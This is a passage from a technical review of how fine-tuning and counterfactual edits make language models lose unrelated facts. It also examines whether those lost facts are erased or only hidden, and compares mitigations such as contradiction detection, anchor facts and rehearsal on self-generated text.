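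After each edit, the researchers tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links. These are the flip rates for Qwen3.5-9B after 30 separate edits, without the extra protection that the researchers tried later:

| Links from the edited fact | Known facts flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% |
| 2 | 79.6% |
| 3 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 76.3% |
| 5 | 74.6% |

The results look more like general damage, with some extra damage close to the edit, than like the errors propagating through connected knowledge that Zhang and colleagues describe. Distance from the edit made little difference after the first link, and five links can join almost any two facts. The United States is the answer to about 17,000 facts in the graph, and years count as entities, so two events can be neighbors just because they happened in the same year.

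Some of the extra damage may be a correct consequence of the edit. If an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the model should also stop answering "France" when asked which country has Paris as its capital. The graph's inverse links contain such facts, and any included in the test would have counted as losses at a distance of one link.

The researchers checked for a general collapse with 50 questions but don't report the scores. Good scores would be strong evidence that the damage follows the links.

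They do report flip rates for all four models in a larger pool of results, which combines all distances:

| Model | Results in the pool | Known facts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28,267 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38,177 | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31,948 | 33.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 40,587 | 21.3% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate is 52 per cent in the pool but averages 80 per cent across the 30 edits in the first table. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two sets probably contain different edits, but the gap is so large for the same model and kind of training that neither figure is a reliable estimate of a typical edit's effect.

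### Facts with popular answers

The study's main finding concerns popularity, which the researchers define as the number of facts in the graph that have a given entity as their answer. Apple Inc. scores 467, and apple, the fruit, scores 4. The score is only loosely related to fame, with a correlation of 0.41 with how often Wikipedia mentions an entity and 0.26 with page views. Some scores are also wrong because 5,037 Wikidata entities appear in the graph under more than one label, which can split their score.

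In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, whether the edited fact was popular or rare. One might expect the opposite, since popular facts probably appear more often in a model's training data.

The pattern seems real, but popularity may not be the cause. A model that doesn't know which country a small town is in may answer "the United States" because that is often right. If the guess is correct, the test counts the fact as known, although the right answer may be only slightly more probable than the others. A small change to the weights could then change the answer. Rare answers are much harder to guess, so a model that gets one right probably knows it. Zhang and colleagues tested each fact with a single wording, which can't separate knowledge from a lucky guess. Lucky guesses would fit the larger losses that Kaplan and colleagues found for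 facts a model got right only some of the time.

Another possibility is that the edit directly damages facts that share its old answer. Training a model to stop giving "the United States" for one company also lowers that answer's score for similar companies, as in the linear memory. Many more facts share a popular answer, so more of them can be damaged this way. The paper doesn't report which wrong answers the models gave, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart. It also acknowledges that the type of relation may matter. Countries, for example, are popular answers, but only to a few kinds of question.

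Zhang and colleagues also claim that editing a popular fact does more damage than editing a rare one. They found this most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B, with noisier results in the other models. But their appendix includes results for Qwen3.5-9B that show the opposite pattern. With ten edits in each group and no extra protection, the average flip rate was 80.5 per cent after edits to popular facts, 77.1 after edits to facts of average popularity, and 85.1 after edits to rare facts. The average for the rare group is less reliable because it had very few neighbors one link away, but this group also had the higher flip rate at three, four and five links. So the evidence that popular facts are vulnerable is much better than the evidence that editing them is especially harmful.

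*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) found that popular knowledge is harder to edit because it has more connections. That finding is about whether an edit holds up, so it doesn't show whether editing a popular fact damages other facts.

### Similar names explain little

An edit about Apple Inc. might damage a fact about Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, simply because the names look alike. To test this, the researchers scored how closely the spelling of the edited entity's name matched that of each neighbor, from 0 for no match to 1 for identical names:

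| Similarity of names | Share of results | Known facts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5% | 35.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2% | 39.2% |
| 0.8 and above | 0.8% | 63.5% |

Near-identical names clearly raise the risk of a flip, but they are so rare that they account for only about 1.4 per cent of flips. The overall correlation between name similarity and flipping was 0.05. Among facts at the same distance from the same edit, the average correlation was almost exactly zero.

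This is good evidence against confusion over spelling, but it doesn't contradict the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that made-up cities with realistic names damage facts about real ones. Kaplan and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were. Milan and Turin share few letters, but a model probably represents them in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this kind of similarity, so key overlap could still explain many of their flips.

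The wording of a question, apart from the names in it, may also matter. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught models about fictional people and found that errors spread mainly between tasks whose questions shared words, even when their meanings differed. Questions about two people's universities can be identical except for the names, so comparing only the names would miss this overlap.

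### Changes in attention

Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share more of the model's machinery for recalling facts. To look for signs of this, they measured how much attention the model paid to the entity's name in a question as it began to answer:

attention lift = share of attention on the name ÷ share of the prompt that the name takes up

A lift of 1 means that the name gets exactly its proportional share. The researchers compared the lift before and after each edit, and averaged the size of the change over facts one link away:

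| Model | After editing a popular fact | After editing a rare fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.956 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.421 | 0.187 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.139 | 0.102 |

Edits to popular facts changed attention more in all three models, but I don't think this explains much. At longer distances the results were mixed, and in Qwen3.5-2B edits to rare facts usually changed attention more. Qwen3.5-2B also had by far the largest changes in attention but fewer flips than Qwen3.5-9B. Zhang and colleagues present the measurement as a diagnostic and don't claim it shows a general cause.

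Dang and colleagues provide better evidence that attention matters, because they measured where it was directed. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities of a group of fictional people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, but the questions about one attribute covered only people who were new to the model. Its accuracy on that attribute for the original group fell by more than half. It also got worse at the other attributes and at real-world questions. As the share of unfamiliar people in the fine-tuning data rose, the model attended less to the names in the questions and made more mistakes.

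A model that gives too little weight to the name in a question will tend to answer from the rest of the question, which could damage its knowledge of almost anyone. Dang and colleagues found that a small amount of new material did much more harm when the training included no familiar facts of the same type. None of the new facts contradicted anything the model had already learned.

### A hundred edits at once

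Zhang and colleagues ran one more test, and it is the closest they come to the claim that 10 to 100 contradictions can destroy up to 80 per cent of unrelated facts. They trained two of the models on a batch of 100 edits from CounterFact, and separately on 100 from MQuAKE-CF, a set of counterfactual edits designed for multi-step questions. They then asked questions that the original model had answered correctly and that had no entities in common with the edits. These are the flip rates without protection:

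| Model | After 100 CounterFact edits | After 100 MQuAKE-CF edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 76.5% | 9.3% |

Three of the four results are near or above 80 per cent. In one respect they are more worrying than those of the original experiment, because the lost facts came from the models' ordinary training, not from a round of training shortly before the edits. They also show that the damage isn't limited to facts linked to the edit, although the test questions may have covered the same relations.

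The fourth result, that Gemma lost eight times as many facts with one dataset as with the other, is the hardest to explain. The edits from MQuAKE-CF may have been easier for Gemma to learn, so that training stopped sooner, or Gemma may have failed to learn them. The questions about other facts may also have been easier. Chance could also play a large part, since the researchers report only one batch from each dataset. When they tried to protect Gemma with 100 randomly chosen facts, its flip rate on MQuAKE-CF rose to 35 per cent, the opposite of what protection should do. Differences of 20 or 30 points between single runs may therefore be due largely to chance.

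### No edit success rate

Zhang and colleagues checked whether each edit worked, but they don't report the success rate or give separate results for the successful edits. This is a serious gap, because Gemma's flip rate of 9 per cent with MQuAKE-CF edits would be good news for anyone who wants to edit a model if nearly all the edits worked, but would mean very little if nearly all of them failed.

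The study also has no matching runs with novel facts, true updates or answers the models already gave, so it can't show whether contradiction or narrow training caused the damage.

Zhang and colleagues' training method might itself be unusually harmful. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights of Qwen 2.5-1.5B on their mixture of known and unknown facts. The model learned just 1 per cent of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on facts it wasn't trained on stayed at 93 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also changed only attention weights, but their models lost far more. They used a learning rate five times as high, though rates for LoRA and for ordinary training aren't directly comparable. Each of their single-fact runs also used 150 questions with the same answer. If attention weights are a poor place to store facts, forcing a fact into them may take an especially destructive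 change.

The editing method can greatly affect how many earlier facts a single model retains. O'Neill and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model retained either 1 or 46 per cent of them, depending on the training examples. They also compared 15 combinations of examples, training methods and types of weight update. Immediately after the model learned a new fact, they measured the gap between how well it could state the fact and how well it could use it. Combinations with larger gaps tended to retain fewer earlier facts after 20 edits, with a rank correlation of −0.68. An experimenter might therefore be able to use the gap after the first edit to predict later damage. Zhang and colleagues' score for edit success can't be used this way, because it doesn't test whether the model can use the new fact.

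### Milder losses in ordinary training

Other studies of recent models have generally found smaller losses, but they used quite different training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models before and after common types of training to follow instructions, reason, or specialize in mathematics or code. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong and subtracted the number expected from guessing on multiple-choice tests. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. They divided the losses by all the questions, including those the model never knew, so their figures would be lower than flip rates for the same damage.

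Kaplan and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. Accuracy on facts kept out of the training fell 7.4 points from its peak, but only 2.6 points from its starting level. This is far less than the loss from a typical single edit in Zhang and colleagues' study. Training on varied material, most of it consistent with what the model has already learned, seems to do much less damage than training on one falsehood worded 150 ways.

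Teaching a model new facts can damage its other knowledge even when the new facts are true. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reports that the more new facts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned, the lower it scored on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught the same model the official codes of 400 biological terms. They also tracked 43 codes the model already knew, and it was more likely to lose those left out of the training than those included. Forty-three codes are too few for a precise estimate, and they counted a code as lost if the model got it wrong after any of 20 rounds, even if it later got it right again.

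A model may lose weakly held facts even when it learns nothing new. Kaplan and colleagues tracked a group of facts that Qwen 2.5-1.5B could produce only occasionally. When they trained the model only on other facts it already knew well, its accuracy on the weak group fell from about 16 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent. Training on a mixture of known and unknown facts hardly affected this group but did more damage to facts the model knew better. The kind of training therefore affects which facts a model loses, so a single ranking of facts by vulnerability is unlikely to hold for every edit.

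### Whether larger models lose less

In Zhang and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-9B lost more than Qwen3.5-2B, but the two largest models lost the least, so damage did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Qwen3.5-2B also had a higher pooled flip rate than either Qwen3.6-27B or Gemma. The pooled rates therefore don't support a caption in the paper that describes the smallest model as the most resistant and larger ones as less stable at long distances.

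These models differ in more than size. Gemma has a different design, and Qwen3.6 is a later generation than Qwen3.5. Each model's test included only facts it recalled correctly before editing, so a model that could recall more obscure facts had more of them to lose. A better comparison would use several sizes of the same model and track only the facts that all of them recalled correctly before editing.

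Evidence from other studies is mixed:

- Kaplan and colleagues found slightly smaller losses in models with 7 to 8 billion weights than in one with 1.5 billion.
- Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually forgot less, although the benefit was marginal when a model was specializing in a subject such as mathematics.
- Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities was the same at every size.
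- *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. Smaller models did lose more of their ability to cite sources.

Larger models may have some protection, but not enough for a developer to rely on. The differences between sizes are mostly modest, whereas O'Neill and colleagues found that the choice of training examples made a very large difference.

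## Whether lost facts are erased or only out of reach

When an edited model fails on a fact it used to get right, its weights may no longer contain what it needs to produce the answer, or they may still contain it but the usual prompt no longer brings it out. In 1966, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone made the same distinction for people, separating the memories a person has from the ones that person can reach at a given moment. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but a developer may need little effort to restore a fact that is still in the weights, whereas an erased one has to be taught again.

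No fact has its own place in the weights, so researchers can't inspect them to see whether a lost fact is still there. They can instead treat the fact as still stored if the model gives the right answer again after some change that doesn't itself contain that answer. Without this condition, every fact would count as stored, because an experimenter can restore any fact by putting it in the prompt or copying back all the original weights.

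### How to test for a hidden fact

| Test | What the experimenter does | How a recovery can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery without replay | Continues training on the new facts alone and keeps testing the old ones | The new facts may resemble the old ones enough to help the model guess |
| Other prompts | Changes what comes before the question and leaves the weights alone | The added text may hint at the answer |
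| Brief retraining | Retrains the model on some of the old facts and tests it on the rest | The retraining may teach patterns that make the rest guessable |
| Reading hidden states | Looks for the right answer in the model's internal states or among its less likely outputs | The model may contain the information but have no way to use it |
| Undoing part of the update | Removes a small part of the weight change | Removing enough of the change just restores the old model |

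In all five tests, a recovery is much better evidence than a failure. If the old answers come back, something in the weights must have produced them, but a failure may only mean that the experimenter tried the wrong prompt or removed the wrong part of the update.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes retraining or editing a model, which produces a new model, from changing the prompt, which tests the same one. So the strongest evidence that a particular model still contains a fact comes from changing only its input. Output probabilities can also hint that a fact remains, without any change to the weights. O'Neill and colleagues found that after Qwen3-4B had stopped answering questions about an invented fact, it typically kept 69 per cent of the gain in log-probability that training had given to a statement of the fact.

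### Ten per cent accuracy, then 96

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used brief retraining to test whether lost facts had been erased. They trained a language model from scratch on 100,000 invented biographies, then on questions about the same people, and then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of starting the last stage, its accuracy on the first set of questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

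The researchers took copies of the model from throughout this training, retrained each copy on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly all of them right, and the copy from the end of training got 96 per cent right. The retraining didn't include the tested answers, and learning one invented person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's, so most of the lost answers must still have been in the weights.

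Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a certain kind of question. As evidence, they report that the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions had, as if undoing it. This is a bit puzzling, because the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones.

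They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on a long series of edits, but scored only the edited facts. So their evidence about unrelated facts comes from teaching a model facts about new people, which don't contradict what it already knew.

### Old facts that come back on their own

Palit and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B, until it recalled every fact about them. Each person had six attributes, such as a hometown and an employer. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half, and gave group A answers from one half and group B answers from the other. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

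Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. In a version of the model with feed-forward layers, recall fell to 53 per cent by step 30, rose to 93 per cent, and later fell to 75 per cent. In the main version, which had only attention layers, it fell to 12 per cent before recovering. Recall of the facts about group B barely fell during the collapse.

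The training never included the old facts, so the model can't have relearned them. The new people's answers also came from the half that couldn't help the model guess about group A. This is very good evidence that most of the facts survived the collapse.

The choice of new answers strongly affected how well the model recalled the old facts. When the 500 new people had answers from both halves, recall declined slowly instead of collapsing. With feed-forward layers, the model still recalled 94 per cent of the old facts after 1,000 steps.

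### Why the old facts move together

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues use a small memory in which every key has a part in common with all the others:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, e is a random direction specific to one fact, and both have length 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Real prompts also have a lot in common, since every question about a hometown uses similar words.

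The memory multiplies the key by a weight matrix, W, to get an internal state, h = W k. It then rescales the state to a fixed length and multiplies it by a second matrix to get a score for each answer.

For a new fact b, let δ_b be the gradient of the model's error with respect to that fact's state, which is the direction in which moving the state would increase the error fastest. Training on n new facts moves the weights the opposite way:

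rate of change of W = −(1/n) Σ δ_b k_bᵀ

An old fact a isn't in the training, but its state depends on the same weights. Multiplying both sides by its key gives:

rate of change of h_a = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · k_a) δ_b

So far this is the usual rule that interference depends on the overlap of keys. But the shared part contributes α to every overlap, and the random parts contribute little, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. To a good approximation, then:

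rate of change of h_a ≈ −α × (average of δ_b)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move in the same direction at the same speed. This movement is the common shift. It is large only if the new facts' errors point in similar directions, as they do when all the new answers are in one half of the vocabulary and every error includes a push toward that half.

Suppose the right answer for an old fact scores 5, the next-best answer in its half scores 3, and the best answer in the other half scores 2. If a common shift adds 4 to every score in the other half, the 2 becomes 6 and the model answers wrongly. The right answer still leads its own half by 2 points, and subtracting 4 from every score in the other half would restore the correct answer.

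At the lowest point of the collapse, the trained transformer recalled only 12 per cent of the facts about group A, but it still ranked the right answer first within the correct half for 86 per cent of all group A facts.

### How normalization reverses the shift

The common shift alone doesn't explain why the facts come back. The explanation also requires normalization, which rescales the whole internal state to a fixed length of √d, where d is its number of dimensions. A larger shift therefore leaves less room for the part of the state that is specific to one fact. If the shift is twice the size of that part, normalization cuts the part to 45 per cent of the size it would have with no shift.

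For a typical new fact, the right answer's lead over what the model currently predicts is:

lead = √d × (s × γ_shared + σ × γ_specific) ÷ √(s² + σ²)

The two γ terms measure how strongly each part of the state favors the right answer, and they are negative when it favors wrong ones. Training moves s in whichever direction increases the lead. Taking the slope with respect to s, and including the factor α from the previous step, gives the equation that Palit and colleagues derive:

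rate of change of s = α√d × σ(σ × γ_shared − s × γ_specific) ÷ (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

The shift grows or shrinks depending on the sign of the expression in brackets. At first, the shared direction moves predictions toward the correct half, so γ_shared is positive. The specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers, so γ_specific is negative, and both terms make the shift grow.

Once the predictions are in the correct half, the shared direction doesn't help distinguish between the answers there, so γ_shared falls to about zero. As the model learns the individual new facts, γ_specific becomes positive, which makes the bracket negative and shrinks the shift. By this stage the shift is obscuring the details that the model needs for the new facts. When training removes the shift from the new facts, it also removes it from the old ones.

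Without normalization, the rate is α × γ_shared, and nothing reverses the shift. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the small memory, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

The recovery is incomplete even with normalization. The pull weakens as the model's errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. The small, random overlaps between keys, which the approximation ignored, also change each old fact differently, and these changes keep accumulating. In the small memory, when the model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. The slow erosion therefore looks like the ordinary damage expected from key overlap.

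### Subtracting the shift

Palit and colleagues tested whether the shift causes the collapse. In the transformer, they averaged the change in the answer scores over all the old facts about one attribute, then subtracted that average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. With feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53 to 99 per cent. When they instead kept only the average change, the model showed a shallower collapse and recovery.

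The same correction was used for every fact about an attribute. It could in effect narrow the model's choice to one half of the answers, but the information linking a particular person to one of the 60 or more answers in that half must have come from the model.

They then tried OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, already trained on ordinary text. As old facts, they used 422 CounterFact facts that the model had learned. The right answer was the top-ranked continuation for 87 per cent of them, and for most of the rest, only a continuation that wasn't an answer ranked higher. They trained one copy of the model on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, and another on real products whose manufacturers the model hadn't learned. None of the new answers began the same way as an answer to an old fact.

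In a large model, questions come in many forms, so there is no single set of scores to average. The researchers looked for the shift in the weights instead. Any weight change can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row, with the largest piece first:

ΔW = a₁u₁v₁ᵀ + a₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If all the new facts push the states in one direction through one shared part of their keys, that push should make up most of the first piece of the weight change, known as the top singular direction. Palit and colleagues removed this piece from the change to each of 112 weight matrices. It typically accounted for about 15 per cent of the change, measured by squared size. As a control, they removed a random piece of the same size.

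| New facts | Training steps | Old facts right | With top direction removed | With random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Removing one direction restored most of the facts the model had lost. The comparison with a random direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a random direction from such a large space hardly changes the model's behavior. Removing the second-largest component would have been a stricter test.

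A more serious concern is that removing the direction also undid some of the new learning. After 400 steps of training on invented people, it cut accuracy on the new facts from 90 to 40 per cent, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier point in training. The researchers therefore compared models with the same accuracy on the new facts. When both had learned 34 per cent of the real products, the model with the direction removed got 88 per cent of the old facts right, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary model. A return to an earlier point in training is therefore an unlikely explanation.

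### When the facts didn't come back

When OLMo learned new facts about invented people, its recall of the old facts partly recovered during training and then declined again. When the new facts were about real products, its recall never recovered and kept falling even after the model had learned all of them.

Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a real product gives some clue to its maker. A car model probably comes from a carmaker, for example, so the shared direction still helps the model choose among the new answers, and training would not tend to remove it. An invented person's name gives no clue to a randomly assigned employer. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differed in other ways, and they studied only one pretrained model.

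Most of the old facts in this case were still in the model, since removing the top direction raised recall from 55 to 79 per cent. A developer who waited for recall to recover would have wrongly concluded that the facts were gone.

### New facts are not counterfactual edits

All of these facts were novel, so the results may not hold for edits that contradict what a model has already learned.

The first is where the new answers come from. Palit and colleagues kept them separate from the old ones, but CounterFact takes its false answers from other records. A thousand such edits therefore spread their answers over much the same vocabulary as the old facts, which is closer to the version of the experiment that produced no collapse. Ten edits have at most ten new answers, so their errors could agree much more, and a small set of edits might cause a common shift even where a large one doesn't.

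However, Palit and colleagues found that collapses were shallower with fewer new facts and deeper at higher learning rates. Clemente and colleagues trained GPT-2 small at about 13 times the learning rate that Palit and colleagues used.

The second difference is that a contradiction also lowers the old answer's score. Edits that move many organizations out of Ankara would all lower Ankara's score, so this effect could become part of a common shift. The derivation allows for this, but these experiments didn't test it.

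A next step is to repeat the OLMo experiment with contradictions. An experimenter could teach a model one set of answers about invented people, then train it on contradictory answers, and remove the top direction after 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. If unrelated facts came back as they did in the original experiment, the damage would be mostly a loss of access.

### Recovering the facts that edits replace

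Researchers have tested counterfactual edits more directly, but on the facts that the edits replaced. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite an old answer or only suppress it. They trained a mask, a pattern that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, to make edited models prefer their old answers again. One mask had to work for all the edits in its training set. They then applied it to edits that it hadn't been trained on:

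| Editor and model | Weights set to zero | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Holmov and colleagues summarize the results by saying that the masks typically remove under 10 per cent of the weights and reverse over 70 per cent of unseen edits, which is roughly right except for ROME on Qwen2.5. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is more probable than the new one, so a mask could succeed partly by making the new answer less probable. The last column gives the results of a stricter test, in which most of the old answers still came back.

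The mask can't contain the answers to facts that weren't used to create it, so this is good evidence that the edits left much of the old knowledge in place. Holmov and colleagues found that edits produce an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers use instead of the original fact. Similarly, after thousands of edits, a layer with enlarged weights can outweigh the rest of the model.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered replaced facts without changing the edited model's weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors that stand in for words, then put it in front of questions about 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top answer matched the unedited model's 80 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a prefix of ordinary text.

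With MEMIT, the learned prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 64 to 87 per cent, depending on the model. But the reduction was about as large for facts that stayed lost as for those that came back, so weakening the edit wasn't enough by itself to recover a fact. Baser and colleagues note that recovering an answer doesn't prove that the original memory is intact.

Their tests on unedited models make both results harder to interpret. The prefix raised the share of facts that these models got right from 36 to 55 per cent, so part of its effect is to draw out facts that ordinary prompts do not. Holmov and colleagues' method mostly lowered recall in unedited models, from 22 per cent to between 4 and 14 per cent in GPT-2 XL, so the mask itself seems to do some damage.

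A replaced fact can partly return without any attempt to recover it. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes an edit that removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, raising the model's error on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91. Two later edits to other subjects lowered the error to 4.85.

None of this shows what happens to unrelated facts. If an edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow, these methods test whether the model can still produce "Ankara" for the university, not for the Turkish Red Crescent. The closest evidence from Holmov and colleagues is a measure of how badly GPT-2 XL predicts ordinary text. ROME edits raised this measure from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7, so some of the general damage went away with the edit. With MEMIT on Llama 3.2, however, the mask made predictions slightly worse.

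The results may not apply to full fine-tuning either, because it updates every layer. ROME and MEMIT leave most layers unchanged, so whatever those layers contribute to a fact survives.

### What "destroyed" can mean

Clemente and colleagues call contradicting updates "catastrophically destructive", but their only evidence is the model's answers. Those answers are evidence of what the model could do after the updates, but they don't show that the facts were gone from the weights. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a model with 10 per cent accuracy had kept nearly all of its facts.

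The timing of the test gives a small clue. When Clemente and colleagues tested GPT-2 small after full fine-tuning, it had already learned nearly all the contradictions but still got most of the old facts wrong. In Palit and colleagues' experiments with invented people, the old facts had partly returned by the time the model had learned the new ones. So either the contradictions eroded GPT-2 small's old facts, or they caused a shift that training never removed, as with the real products, and the model's answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

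Brief retraining could show whether the lost facts are erased or only out of reach, and it would take little compute on a model as small as GPT-2. An experimenter could retrain the damaged model on 1,000 of the 2,000 old facts and test it on the other 1,000. A second copy of GPT-2 that had never learned any of the 2,000 should get the same retraining as a control, because CounterFact answers are easier to guess than invented birthdays. If the damaged model did much better than the control on the test, many of the facts would still have been in its weights.

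Until someone runs a test like this, it is safer to say that the model lost the ability to answer than that its knowledge was destroyed. Researchers have often recovered lost facts in other settings, so some of these facts probably survived, but there is no good basis for estimating how many.

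## Ways to limit the damage and what each costs

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a model from losing old facts when it is edited. They have tested most of these methods by adding new facts or skills, not by contradicting existing facts, so good results may not carry over to counterfactual edits.

### Detecting contradictions before training

Clemente and colleagues suggest screening each statement before training on it. Their detector runs the model on the statement and computes the gradients that training would use, but leaves the weights unchanged. It summarizes each layer's activations and gradients with simple statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation and quartiles. A standard classifier uses these statistics to label the statement as familiar, novel or contradicting. Another version uses only the model's output probabilities.

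| What the classifier uses | Accuracy, original GPT-2 small | Accuracy, GPT-2 small after training on the familiar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Gradients | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Activations and gradients | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Output probabilities | 98.3% | 97.8% |

The 99.5 per cent figure is for a model that had just learned the familiar facts. Such a model makes almost no error on them, so their gradients are close to zero and easy to recognize. The results for the original model are a better guide to normal use. Output probabilities worked best on that model, and they also require less computation because they don't need gradients.

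Even those results probably overstate how well a classifier would sort real updates. All the statements were short sentences built on CounterFact's templates. A classifier could identify the novel ones by their odd invented names, then sort the others by checking whether the model gave a high probability to the last few words. A real update might be one clause in a long news story, and might conflict with only part of what the model has learned.

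The test also used roughly equal numbers of each kind of statement. Suppose instead that 1,000 of 100,000 incoming statements contradict the model, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,000. It would flag 950 contradictions and 4,950 other statements, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

Detection preserves facts only if the developer then drops the flagged updates or handles them some other way. It also does not reduce damage from narrow training.

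### Anchoring a few old facts

Rehearsal, also called replay, mixes old material into the training on new facts. Zhang and colleagues use a light form of it. They choose a small set of old questions, called anchors, and penalize the model if its answers to them change:

total loss = loss on the new facts + 0.1 × Σ divergence(original model, edited model)

The sum is over the anchors, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and original models' output probabilities. Because the penalty uses the original model's outputs as the reference, it doesn't require a list of correct answers.

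Facts with popular answers had flipped most often in their earlier tests, so they expected such facts to make the best anchors. They compared 100 of these with 100 random facts, 100 facts with rare answers, and 100 questions worded similarly to the edits. These are the flip rates after 100 edits in one batch:

| Anchors | Qwen3.5-9B, CounterFact | Gemma-4-31B-it, CounterFact | Qwen3.5-9B, MQuAKE-CF | Gemma-4-31B-it, MQuAKE-CF |
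|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 76.5% | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Popular | 72.1% | 55.7% | 41.4% | 6.2% |
| Random | 76.4% | 68.5% | 48.3% | 35.1% |
| Rare | 86.3% | 65.9% | 69.8% | 17.5% |
| Similar | 79.6% | 77.7% | 50.7% | 8.2% |

Popular anchors did best in all four columns. The test questions shared no entities with the anchors, so the improvement wasn't simply the result of training on the tested facts. Popular anchors also did best in the 30 separate edits to Qwen3.5-9B, where they lowered the average flip rate from 79.8 to 68.0 per cent. Using as few as five anchors still helped somewhat.

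This is decent evidence that anchoring helps, but weaker evidence that popularity is the right way to choose anchors. With Qwen3.5-9B, popular anchors beat random ones by only 4 and 7 points in the batch tests, and each result comes from a single batch. The ranking of the other anchors also changed between tests. Rare anchors did better than random ones with the separate edits, at 71.6 against 74.7 per cent, but much worse with both batches on the same model.

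We can't learn much about key overlap from the results for similar anchors. Anchors close to an edit should mainly protect other facts close to it, and these test questions shared no entities with the edits.

Anchoring takes some extra computation, because each training step also has to process anchor questions. More seriously, it may protect old facts by making the edits fail, which we can't check without edit success rates. The remaining damage is also severe. On CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B kept 28 per cent of known facts with the best anchors, up from 10 per cent.

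### Rehearsing text that the model wrote

A hundred anchors cover only a tiny part of what a model has learned. The model's original training text would cover far more, but most developers who fine-tune a model don't have it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use text generated by the model instead. They freeze a copy of the model, sample text from it, and penalize the model during training if its predictions on that text drift from the copy's.

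Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced a range of texts, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Ordinary fine-tuning to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, lowered the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding the penalty on self-generated text almost entirely prevented this drop.

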